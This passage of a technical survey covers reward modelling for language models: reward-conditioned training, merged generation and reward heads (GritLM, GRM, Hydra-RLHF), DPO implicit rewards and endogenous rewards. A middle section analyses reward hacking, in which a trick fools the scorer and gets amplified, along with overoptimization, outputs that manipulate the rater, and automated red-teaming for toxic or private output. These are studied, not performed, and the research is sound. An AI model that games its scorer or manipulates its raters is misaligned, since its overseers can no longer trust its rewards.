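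### How it compares with reinforcement learning

In these experiments, conditioning on a reward worked better than PPO, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly, and used less compute. Korbak's team also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left the results out because they were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

Quark succeeded partly because it learns from the model's own fresh attempts, as reinforcement learning does. Lu's team describe it as a reinforcement learning algorithm. When the original GPT-2 wrote the new continuations instead of the model in training, the toxicity figure on validation prompts was 18.3% rather than 3.5%. Rewards-in-Context depended less on fresh samples. Its first stage used only existing data and already gave good results, which the second stage improved.

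These results come from experiments between 2022 and 2024 on models with at most 7 billion parameters. The rewards measured toxicity, sentiment, style and human preference, and the reinforcement learning baselines used PPO. The experiments therefore do not show how conditioning would compare with GRPO on mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer and a model can improve through many attempts. Developers of large models such as Kimi K2 still use reinforcement learning.

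### Getting a score from the tags

A model that learned with the tag first can also score a response, by comparing how likely the response is after each tag. For "good" and "bad" tags, Bayes' rule gives

P(good | x, y) = π(y | x, good) · P(good | x) / [π(y | x, good) · P(good | x) + π(y | x, bad) · P(bad | x)]

P(good | x) is the prior, the share of responses to this prompt that are good. Dividing the top and bottom by the top gives the function σ from the Bradley–Terry model:

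P(good | x, y) = σ(log π(y | x, good) − log π(y | x, bad) + log [P(good | x) / P(bad | x)])

If good and bad responses are equally common, the last term is zero. Suppose the log probability of a response is −40 after the "good" tag and −42 after the "bad" tag. The difference is 2, and σ(2) = 0.88, so the response has an 88% probability of being good. If only one response in ten is good, the last term is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, and the probability falls to 45%. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

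Without the prior, the formula is contrastive scoring with trained tags instead of handwritten prompts. The formula also works with more than two ratings, so Quark's five reward tokens would give a probability for each of the five groups. Scoring this way requires a pass over the response for every tag, while LaMDA needs only a few tokens at the end. The three reward-conditioned systems relied on external scorers throughout, and their experiments tested the tags as instructions for writing, not how accurately they would score responses.

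The calculation depends on how well the model has learned the tags. If the model ignores them, the two log probabilities are equal and every response gets the prior as its score. Small errors can be worse, because they add up over the tokens. If the "good" tag makes each token of a response 2% more likely for reasons unrelated to quality, the gap between the log probabilities reaches 5.9 over 300 tokens, which gives a score above 99%. Even a model that has learned the tags well reproduces the faults of the scorer that assigned them, as Lu's team acknowledge about Quark and the Perspective API.

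In Quark, the meaning of a tag also changes during training. The top tag marks the best fifth of the current pool, and the pool improves as new text is added. Text that starts in the top group may therefore fall into a lower one, which lowers its implied score.

Requests for rewards above any in the training data are another weak point. Bayes' rule doesn't define a probability conditional on a rating that never occurs. A model that reads rewards as ordinary numbers will still respond to such a request, but its response depends on how it extrapolates. In a test with one reward, Yang and colleagues found that the rewards their model obtained rose with the rewards they requested, and thought the pattern could continue beyond the training range. Even if it does, that helps only with writing responses. Scores based on an unseen rating would still be unreliable, because the model has no examples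 of responses with that rating to learn from.

### Is requesting a reward safer than maximising it?

On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good* argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback tends to remove any variation that affects the reward, while conditioning on a rating still aims to produce text that resembles the training distribution. This makes conditioning better for someone who wants to choose from several different suggestions. Other forum users have argued that a model that imitates examples won't deliberately do things that nobody in the examples would do, while reinforcement learning may find creative and harmful ways to earn reward.

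The mathematics supports part of this argument. By Bayes' rule, conditioning on a "good" rating multiplies the original probability of each response by its chance of getting that rating:

π(y | x, good) ∝ π(y | x) · P(good | x, y)

The best policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the original probability by exp(r(x, y) / β). If the reward is log P(good | x, y), this factor equals P(good | x, y) raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, reinforcement learning has exactly the same target as conditioning on a good rating. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so reinforcement learning favors highly rated responses more strongly.

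Suppose one response in 1,000 uses a trick to fool the scorer. Responses with the trick have a 99% chance of a "good" rating, and the others have a 90% chance. Conditioning on "good" raises the share of responses with the trick from 0.10% to 0.11%. Reinforcement learning raises it to 0.26% with β = 0.1 and to 93% with β = 0.01. The safety benefit therefore comes from weak optimisation, which a strong KL penalty can also provide.

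Repeated conditioning can lose this benefit. If developers train a model on its own "good" responses, rate its new responses and repeat, each round multiplies the probabilities by P(good | x, y) again. In the idealised case, 100 rounds have the same effect as β = 0.01. Quark's KL penalty and pool of older samples both work against this, but the risk applies to any method that keeps conditioning on its own best outputs.

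One reply on the forums questioned whether conditioning preserves more variety than PPO, given how few language models used it at the time. Quark compared the two directly, and both produced 0.80 unique word pairs relative to text length, versus 0.85 for the original GPT-2. Korbak's team found that tagged pretraining made text somewhat less diverse than standard pretraining, though without a collapse. These measures count words, so they could miss differences in the variety of ideas or plans, which matter more for the safety argument.

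Other replies argued that the contrast between the methods is overstated. Conditioning a model to do something useful also selects outputs for their expected effects, so a request for a very high rating may produce text that manipulates the rater. Reinforcement learning, as developers normally use it, reinforces behavior the model has already produced and doesn't by default require the model to plan how to get reward.

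Conditioning did not make models robust to deliberate attack either. Korbak and colleagues used another language model to search for prompts that would draw out toxic text, personal information or badly styled code. Models pretrained with tags resisted the toxicity and personal information attacks much better than models with standard pretraining, by up to a factor of ten. But their scores kept getting worse through all ten rounds of the search, with no clear sign of leveling off.

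A malicious user could also misuse a reward-conditioned model by asking for a low harmlessness score, because the model has learned to produce bad text on request. Lu and colleagues point out that developers can delete Quark's low-reward tokens before release, which should make such text less likely. Rewards-in-Context writes its rewards as ordinary numbers, so it has no low-reward tokens to delete. Yang's team recommend additional checks and filters.

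## GritLM: one model for generation and embeddings, and its counterpart with a reward head

LaMDA and the reward-conditioned models handle scores as text, through the same output that generates responses. GritLM gives a language model a second kind of output, a vector that represents the meaning of a text. Cai and colleagues cited GritLM as a precedent for their merged system. A reward head is a close counterpart because it also takes the network's internal state as input, but converts it to a single number.

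### Why language models make poor embeddings

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Software usually compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A search engine can embed all its documents in advance, embed each query as it arrives, and return the documents with the closest embeddings.

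To get embeddings from a language model, developers use its hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token while predicting the next one, because having it write out thousands of precise numbers as text for every document would be impractical. In an ordinary language model, hidden states make poor embeddings. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (Muennighoff, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 2 70B scored 35.6 on MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests, while BGE Large, an embedding model with about one two-hundredth as many parameters, scored 64.2.

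One cause is the training objective, next-token prediction, which trains hidden states to help predict the next word but doesn't push texts with the same meaning toward the same vector. Another cause is causal attention, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. In "the bank of the river", the hidden state for "bank" can't reflect the word "river".

Fine-tuning a language model on embedding tasks fixes this but destroys the model's ability to write. When Muennighoff's team trained Mistral 7B only to embed and then reattached its output layer for text, the model scored 23.5% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and solved none of the programming problems.

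### How GritLM does both

GritLM is Mistral 7B fine-tuned jointly on generation and embedding. The form of the prompt selects the task. For an embedding, the prompt contains an optional instruction, such as a description of the search task, followed by a special marker and the text. The network then uses bidirectional attention, in which every token can draw on every other, and the embedding is the average of the final hidden states over the text's tokens. The average excludes the instruction's tokens, but they still affect it through attention. For generation, the network uses causal attention and predicts one token at a time.

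Each task has its own loss. The embedding loss is contrastive, which means that it compares a correct match with incorrect ones. A batch contains M queries, each with a matching document, and the other queries' documents serve as wrong answers:

L_emb = −(1/M) Σᵢ log [exp(τ · cos(qᵢ, dᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · cos(qᵢ, dⱼ))]

Here qᵢ and dᵢ are the embeddings of query i and its document, and τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences between similarities. Suppose τ is 10 and a query has a similarity of 0.8 to its own document and 0.5 and 0.3 to two others. The fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵ + e³) ≈ 0.95, so the loss is about 0.055. If the first two similarities were swapped, the fraction would be about 0.05 and the loss about 3.055.

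With just one wrong document, the loss for a query becomes

−log σ(τ · cos(q, right) − τ · cos(q, wrong))

This is the ranking loss for reward models, with scaled similarity as the score. An embedding model therefore learns to rank documents for a query much as a reward model learns to rank responses to a prompt.

The generation loss is the usual one for next-token prediction, and the total is a weighted sum:

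L_gen = −(1/N) Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

L = λ_emb · L_emb + λ_gen · L_gen

N is the number of tokens in the responses. The two losses use different data, so their batch sizes can differ. GritLM trained for 1,253 steps, each with 2,048 embedding examples and 256 text examples. That makes about 2.6 million embedding examples, or 1.36 passes through the available data. In 2019, Ziegler's team had the opposite imbalance, training far more on writing than on scoring.

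Muennighoff's team gave the embedding loss more weight, so that it started about four times as large as the generation loss. They reasoned that Mistral could already generate text but had not been trained to produce embeddings. The embedding loss fell quickly, and the two losses were about equal for most of training.

### What sharing the weights cost

To measure the effect of combining the tasks, Muennighoff's team also trained a version of the model on each task alone, for the same number of steps:

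| Training | Embedding average (56 datasets) | Generation average (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 66.8 | 55.5 |
| Embedding only | 66.8 | 7.6 |
| Generation only | 41.2 | 55.2 |

The joint model matched both the generation-only and embedding-only models. Its slight lead in generation came from one test, the GSM8K math problems, where it scored 57.5 against 52.0. It did slightly worse than the generation-only model on four of the other five tests. The results show that one model can do both tasks well, but they are weak evidence that learning to embed improves generation.

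Training the joint model also took more computation, because every step processed both kinds of data. An early version averaged 52.9 on generation, against 55.2 for a model trained only to generate. Muennighoff and colleagues traced this gap to how they averaged the generation loss. Weighting every response equally gives each token in a long response less influence, which teaches the model to write short answers. Weighting every token equally avoids this, and the final version mixes the two weightings.

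After this training, the team tuned GritLM on preference data with a method called KTO, without further embedding training, and the model largely kept its embedding ability. Its generation average rose from 55.5 to 57.4, while its embedding average fell from 66.8 to 66.7. In a larger version based on Mixtral 8x7B, the embedding average fell from 65.7 to 65.2.

### Using both skills together

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This normally takes one network for embedding and another for generation, and both have to process the question and the documents. GritLM does both jobs, so it can store the keys and values from embedding a document and reuse them when it writes the answer.

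With a 4,000-token document, this cut the response time on a CPU from 14.2 to 5.3 seconds, which is the paper's headline saving of over 60%. On a GPU, which processes a long input in parallel, the saving was 31%. The stored keys and values for 2.7 million documents took up about 30 terabytes, compared with 43 gigabytes for the ordinary index and the documents' text. Reusing only 250 tokens saved almost no time.

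Reusing the documents' keys and values raised the share of questions answered correctly from 30.5% to 33.4%, but reusing those of the question lowered it to 25.5%. Most of that drop came from a mismatch in attention, because GritLM embeds text with bidirectional attention but generates it with causal attention. Reusing both lowered accuracy to about the level without any documents. A merged reward model that reads the cache from generation would have the same problem, so it has to score text with the same kind of attention it uses to generate it.

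After GritLM finds documents by comparing embeddings, it can also read the top ten and write out a better order. This raised the average retrieval score from 57.4 to 57.9, with gains on 14 of 15 datasets. The model is judging its own output here, but only its ranking of documents that other people wrote, and the new order has no effect on training.

### Unified models since 2024

These results date from early 2024, when GritLM had the highest MTEB score among open models. Newer systems do much better on harder searches. *GEM* (Shen and Macdonald, 2026) reports a score of 20.9 for GritLM on BRIGHT, a test where finding the right document takes reasoning, and 29.1 for its own 4-billion-parameter model. That model first writes out what the user seems to want and what would make a document relevant. It then processes one extra token, whose hidden state becomes the embedding. Without the writing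 step, its score fell to 21.0, so most of its lead over GritLM depended on generating text before embedding.

GEM is also a newer test of whether sharing one model lowers embedding performance. Shen and Macdonald trained another version on the same data without the generation loss, and gave it GEM's written reasoning to embed. This version scored 30.0 on BRIGHT, a statistically significant 0.9 points more than GEM, but it could no longer write properly and produced repetitive text or mixtures of languages. Sharing therefore lowered embedding performance slightly here, whereas GritLM had shown no loss, but the version trained only for embedding needed a second model to write the reasoning in order to reach its score.

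*ULME* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GritLM is only partly unified, because it uses different attention for each task and neither task's loss directly trains the other. ULME uses causal attention throughout. It inserts four trainable tokens, called slots, between the question and the answer, and takes the main embedding from the first slot. A third loss trains the last slot to predict the average hidden state of the answer, which lets the embedding side learn from what the model would write. This loss treats the answer's hidden states as fixed targets, so no gradient flows through them.

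Two of the paper's ablations, on a 7-billion-parameter model, are relevant to reward heads. Without the slots, the question's last hidden state had to serve as the embedding and also predict the first word of the answer. This lowered the embedding score from 63.8 to 58.6 and MMLU accuracy from 76.5% to 74.5%. Without the third loss, the embedding score fell to 60.2 and generation hardly changed. Sharing the network worked better when each task used its own hidden state, and better still when one task's results helped to train the other.

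ULME generally matched or outperformed the same base model trained on the same text without embeddings at generation, but some of this advantage came from a smaller drop from the base model's original performance. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 91.2 before this training, 78.6 after training on text alone and 89.5 as ULME.

*GRACE* (2025) links embeddings to reinforcement learning more directly by using the contrastive signal as a reward for a model that generates text. This reward measures how useful the text is for representing meaning, not how good it is as a response.

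### A reward head beside a language head

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea of two losses on one network to reward models. In a standard scalar reward model, a reward head with random initial weights replaces the language head. Early in training, the poor gradients from this head can distort what the network learned in pretraining. The reward model may then judge well only the kinds of responses it saw in training.

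Their system, GRM (for "Generalizable Reward Model"), keeps the original language head and trains it alongside the reward head, on the same hidden states:

L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

L_reward is the Bradley–Terry ranking loss, and α sets the weight of the text loss. The simplest text loss uses only the chosen response in each preference pair:

L_text = −log σ(β · log π(chosen | x))

A long response has a log probability far below zero, so the formula comes close to β times the ordinary next-token loss. The other two versions also use the rejected response. One trains the language head to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model. The other omits the reference model to save memory.

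The theoretical argument for GRM starts from a worst case. It looks for a reward model that fits the labels while giving as little reward as possible to the policy that best exploits it:

minimise L_reward + γ · max over π of {E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)}

The inner problem is the usual reinforcement learning objective, which has an exact solution. Substituting that solution, with some further assumptions, gives the ranking loss plus losses on generated text. However, the derivation applies to the policy implied by the rewards, while GRM uses a language head with its own weights, so the derivation motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

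The main experiments trained Gemma 2B on either 400,000 or 40,000 preference pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly in a held-out set from the same source and in two unfamiliar test sets. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chat responses.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
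|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, trained head | 400,000 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Standard | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Average or minimum of three models | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM, simplest text loss | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Standard | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| GRM, simplest text loss | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The text loss helped a little on familiar data and much more on HHH-Alignment. GRM trained on 40,000 pairs did better on both unfamiliar sets than the standard model trained on ten times as many. An ensemble of three reward models was slightly better on MT-Bench with the larger dataset, but required training three networks.

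Yang and colleagues also used GRM as the reward model in PPO and to choose the best of several responses. They found that it reduced overoptimization, in which a policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its responses falls. They measured quality with a larger reward model, not human judgment. The policy was a separate model, so GRM's language head only improved the scoring.

### How well Hydra-RLHF's shared network scored

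Hydra-RLHF also has a language head and a reward head, but uses both. Its supervised stage offers another test of whether learning to write improves scoring. Santacroce and colleagues compared its reward head with a separate reward model on held-out preference pairs:

| Model and dataset | Separate reward model | Hydra-RLHF's reward head |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, responses ranked by GPT-4 | 93.5% | 95.4% |
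| Llama 7B, open-source assistant data | 76.8% | 85.5% |
| Llama 7B, summaries | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| Llama 7B, StackExchange answers | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| OPT 1.3B, responses ranked by GPT-4 | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| OPT 1.3B, open-source assistant data | 77.8% | 81.0% |

The shared network scored better in five of the six comparisons, but the gain was large only on the assistant data. The team tuned the training settings for the two designs separately, so some of that gain may come from better settings.

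Together with GRM, this result supports a hope Ziegler's team had in 2019, that training on text generation would make a model better at scoring. Sareen and colleagues' two-headed model got worse at judging, but the difference may come from how the models were trained. Theirs was learning mathematics by reinforcement learning, while both heads in GRM and in the supervised stage of Hydra-RLHF learned from a fixed set of preference pairs.

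That design limits which data developers can use. Ordinary instruction data has no rejected responses, so it can't train the reward head. When the data ranks several responses to a prompt, Santacroce's team keep only the pairs that include the best one, because otherwise the language head would learn to imitate weaker responses. GritLM avoids both problems by using separate batches for each task.

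Sharing the network mainly made training faster. Santacroce's team used the saved memory to process four examples at once instead of one, which cut PPO's time per example from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds. Some pipelines use a separate reward model that is smaller than the policy, and sharing would save less there.

### Keeping the gradients apart

A reward head can also read a language model's hidden states without changing them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for the video platform Kuaishou in *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation*. Its generator recommends an item by writing a short sequence of codes that identifies it, much as a language model writes tokens. For each possible next code, a small reward head estimates how likely the user is to respond to the item it leads to, for example by clicking on it.

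The generator and the reward head train on the same batches, with a total loss of

L = L_gen + λ · L_reward

The head's first layer combines a vector for the candidate code, e, with two hidden states from the generator:

u = ReLU(W · [e; sg(h₁); sg(h₂)])

The stop-gradient function sg passes the hidden states forward unchanged but blocks gradients from flowing back through them. The reward loss can therefore change W and the rest of the head, but not the generator.

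When the system makes a recommendation, it ranks each candidate code j by

log P(j) + R(j) / β, where R(j) = log [r(j) / (1 − r(j))]

P(j) is the generator's probability for the code, and r(j) is the head's estimate of the chance of a click. The rule comes from the exact solution for reward maximisation with a KL penalty, applied one code at a time. Suppose one code has P(j) = 0.5 and r(j) = 0.1, and another has P(j) = 0.2 and r(j) = 0.3. With β = 1, their totals are −2.89 and −2.46, so the second ranks higher. With β = 5, the totals are −1.13 and −1.78, so the first ranks higher.

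In a two-week test on live traffic, the system raised the click rate by 0.39% and the time users spent watching live streams by 0.69%, compared with the version already in use. The company can switch to another goal, such as follows or gifts, by changing the reward head but not the generator.

Separating the gradients guarantees that learning to score won't damage the generator, but it also prevents either task from improving the other. It may also limit the scorer. In the GRM experiments, a reward head on a frozen network ranked 63.8% of familiar pairs correctly, compared with 72.1% when training also adjusted the network. The recommender is less constrained than the frozen network because generation training still improves its hidden states, but they never adapt to scoring.

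### How far the precedent carries

GritLM is good evidence that one set of weights can support both generation and a second task trained with a ranking loss. A reward model's loss has the same form, so the result is relevant to merged reward models even though GritLM's second task produces embeddings rather than scores. GRM and Hydra-RLHF show that generation can also be combined with actual reward modeling, with some benefit to the scoring.

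None of this tests a model that learns from its own changing scores. If GritLM embeds a document badly, a search returns the wrong result, but the error doesn't affect how the model learns to write. A scoring error in a self-scoring model would, so a weakness that hardly affects an average over 56 datasets could matter a great deal.

GritLM's embedding tests also use the same documents before and after training, whereas a self-scoring model has to score responses that change as it trains. The KTO stage comes closest to testing this, since the embeddings still performed well after the model's writing changed. But the preference labels came from outside the model, and the embedding tests did not use the text it had learned to write.

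The systems with a reward head don't do this either. GRM scored a separate policy, and the Kuaishou recommender used its scores to choose outputs, not to train the generator. Hydra-RLHF did train its policy on scores from the shared network, but it froze that network first. A stop-gradient would not remove the need for such a precaution. It prevents the reward head's training from changing the generator, but if reinforcement learning then changes the generator's hidden states, the reward head has to score from hidden states unlike those it was trained on.

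## Rewards read from the model's own probabilities

A language model already assigns a probability to every response, so developers can compute a reward from those probabilities without adding a reward head or asking the model for a verdict. Contrastive scoring compares a response's probability under two prompts. The best-known version compares the probabilities from a trained model with those from the model it started from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used that comparison to train models on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

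### From a reward to a policy and back

DPO starts from the usual objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π₀. That divergence is the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over the policy's own responses, so both terms are averages over the same responses. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

minimise E[log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) − r(x, y) / β]

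Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the first logarithm, where it multiplies π₀. The product π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) isn't yet a probability distribution, since its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), makes it one:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

For each prompt, the quantity to minimise is now

KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. The formula for π* is the exact formula behind Cai and colleagues' conversions. Rearranging it gives the reward as β · log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x).

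Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β · log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β · log [π*(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β · log [π*(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)])

Each of the two remaining terms is an implicit reward. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log probability of one response by 5 and lowered that of another by 2. Their implicit rewards are 0.5 and −0.2, a difference of 0.7. Since σ(0.7) = 0.67, the model's implied probability that a person prefers the first response is 67%.

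DPO replaces π* with the model being trained and minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over labelled pairs. This is the ordinary ranking loss for reward models, with the implicit reward replacing the output of a reward head. In the example, if the first response is the chosen one, the loss is 0.40. The update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. If the model had favoured the rejected response by the same margin, the weight would be 0.67. Rafailov's team found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

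One training run therefore produces a model that can both generate text and score it. Scoring still requires the reference model, so this approach saves memory over a separate reward model of the same size only if the reference model is already loaded for the KL penalty.

With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO generally did as well as PPO or better. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, against 57% for PPO's, and people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These tests measured the quality of the models' writing. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well a DPO policy generalises compared with one that learns from an explicit reward.

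### A high score for an unlikely response

An implicit reward measures how much more likely training has made a response, not how likely the response is. Suppose that in the example above, the reference model gave the better response a log probability of −60 and the worse one −50, and training changed these to −55 and −52. The implicit reward favors the better response, but the model is still about 20 times (e³) as likely to write the worse one.

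In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a case where DPO stops being equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they add constraints to prevent it. But by the paper's equations, the best policy for reinforcement learning would have the same fault, because the KL penalty holds it close to a poor reference model. With a reward difference of 0.7 and β of 0.1, that policy also moves the gap in log probability from −10 to −3. With either method, a merged model can rank a pair correctly and still be more likely to write the worse response.

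### Endogenous reward: scoring without preference data

DPO needs labeled pairs, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that ordinary next-token training alone gives a model a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward.

Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from examples of behavior and looks for a reward that would explain them. The version they use assigns a value Q(s, a) to each possible next token a after the text so far, s. This value covers the token's own reward and the value of what can follow. The method chooses Q to maximise the sum, over all tokens in the training text, of

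Q(s, a) − α · log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b) / α)

Here b runs over the whole vocabulary, and α is a fixed scale, like a sampling temperature. A language model computes a raw number for each token, called a logit, and converts logits f into probabilities by

π(a | s) = exp(f(s, a) / α) / Σ_b exp(f(s, b) / α)

The logarithm of this probability, multiplied by α, is exactly the expression above with f in place of Q. Next-token training therefore maximises the same objective, and its solution, the logits, also solves the inverse reinforcement learning problem. The reward for one token is then

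r̂(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′) = α · log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where s′ is the text after adding the token and V(s) = α · log Σ_b exp(f(s, b) / α). Adding up the tokens of a response cancels every V except the first:

r̂(x, y) = α · log π(y | x) + V(x)

In an example with α = 1, a two-token response has log probabilities of −0.7 and −1.2, and V is 12 at the prompt, 10.5 after the first token and 0 at the end. The token rewards are −0.7 + 12 − 10.5 = 0.8 and −1.2 + 10.5 − 0 = 9.3. They add up to 10.1, which is the total log probability, −1.9, plus the value of V at the prompt, 12.

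V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so this reward ranks responses by how likely the model is to write them. It needs no reference model. It tends to favor short responses, because each additional token lowers the log probability.

#### What the theorems assume

The first theorem bounds the error in the preferences predicted by the endogenous reward. It assumes that whoever produced the training text wrote optimally for the true reward, apart from some randomness. If the model's log probability for every token is within ε of that writer's, the predicted preference probabilities are off by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the response.

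For a 1,000-token response with α = 1, this limit is below 1 only if ε is below 0.002. A probability can't be off by more than 1, so a larger ε gives no useful guarantee. ε is the largest error for any token in any context, including rare ones.

The assumption about the writers is also a strong one for web text, which contains many errors. As Rafailov's team argued, a model should be able to recognize a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. Ranking answers by likelihood would reward the misconception for being common.

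According to the second theorem, training on the endogenous reward can reduce the errors that accumulate when a model imitates text one token at a time. The upper limit on the loss from these errors grows with the square of the response's length before reinforcement learning and in proportion to the length afterward, so making a response ten times as long raises the limit tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Because these are upper limits, they don't prove that a particular model will improve.

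#### What the experiments tested

The experiments used a different total, which gave early tokens more weight because, according to Li and colleagues, they influence the later ones. On most of the tests, each token counted 5% less than the one before, so the first 20 tokens of a long response had 64% of the weight. On RM-Bench, each token counted 7% less than the one before, down to a minimum weight of 3%.

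With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel, so the reward in the experiments depends partly on V. Next-token training doesn't determine V, because adding the same number to every logit at one position changes V but leaves the probabilities there unchanged. Neither theorem covers this reward. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards can explain the same behavior. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on their work, calls the recovered reward unique, but only in the sense that it is the smallest that fits the data.

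On RM-Bench, they compared the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three judge prompts given to the same model, and with reward models that other developers had trained. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly:

| Scorer | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Judge prompt, probability of "Yes" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
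| Judge prompt, comparing two responses | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 61.4 |
| Judge prompt, written score from 1 to 10 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 75.5 | 44.2 |
| Skywork, trained, 8 billion parameters | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron, trained, 340 billion parameters | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Tulu 2, implicit reward from DPO, 13 billion parameters | 66.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 85.4 | 63.8 |

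The endogenous reward beat all three judge prompts on average. The written scores did worse than guessing, probably because ties counted as errors. The paper also reports that the endogenous reward surpassed the trained reward models, but its lead over Skywork is only 0.1 points. That is smaller than a discrepancy in the table, which lists the endogenous reward's average as 70.2 although its four domain scores average 71.5. The endogenous reward did better than Skywork on chat but worse on math, code and safety, and it was not far above chance on math and code.

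Instructions in the prompt changed the scoring as intended. With a prompt describing academic preferences, the endogenous reward ranked 76.9% of academic pairs correctly. With a prompt describing entertainment preferences, it ranked 72.1% of entertainment pairs correctly, but only 30.4% of academic pairs.

Li's team then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, using a frozen copy of the same model to compute the endogenous reward. Average accuracy on five math tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The team compared the trained model only with the original, so the result doesn't show how this reward compares with one based on checking answers, or how much of the gain came from tidier output. In the paper's sample response, the original model drifted into writing Python code and making up the code's output.

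The undiscounted formula suggests that such training helps when the model's most common answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. The reward is the log probability under the original model, so maximising it concentrates the policy on responses that were already likely. If α and β are both 1, the best policy squares the original probabilities and rescales them, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Li and colleagues warn that the method could amplify a model's biases, and suggest occasional corrections from people or rules. They also argue that a second round of training would add nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for its reward.

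*Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning, but measures each token's reward against a baseline, which is closer to DPO's comparison with a reference model.

### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

Earlier studies had found that implicit rewards ranked new responses less accurately than reward heads. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two when trained from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss.

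Razin's team proved that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This contradicts the explanation that its job is harder because it must learn to do both. The model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 148, so a model that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct response could still have less than a one-in-a-billion chance after training.

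They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model with an implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a reward head, but never generated a valid route itself.

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. A reward head reads the hidden state after the whole response. In a simplified analysis that keeps the hidden states fixed, one training step on a pair changes the reward of a new response in proportion to

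h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where each h is a hidden state. A paraphrase of the chosen response usually has a similar hidden state, so its reward rises too.

An implicit reward adds up the log probabilities of particular tokens. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, raising one token's probability lowers others. Suppose a model's probabilities for a one-word reply are 0.40 for "Yes", 0.40 for "No", 0.10 for "Sure" and 0.10 for "Nope", and it is trained on a pair that prefers "Yes" to "No". With fixed hidden states, the new probabilities might be 0.67, 0.17, 0.08 and 0.08. "Sure" and "Nope" have both fallen from 0.10 to 0.08, so they get the same negative reward even though they mean opposite things. Razin and colleagues proved that under these conditions an implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance.

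For longer responses, implicit rewards can be less accurate than chance on paraphrases. The team wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. Reward heads and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward heads were right 100% of the time and the implicit rewards 2% of the time, so training had pushed the paraphrases' implicit rewards in the wrong direction.

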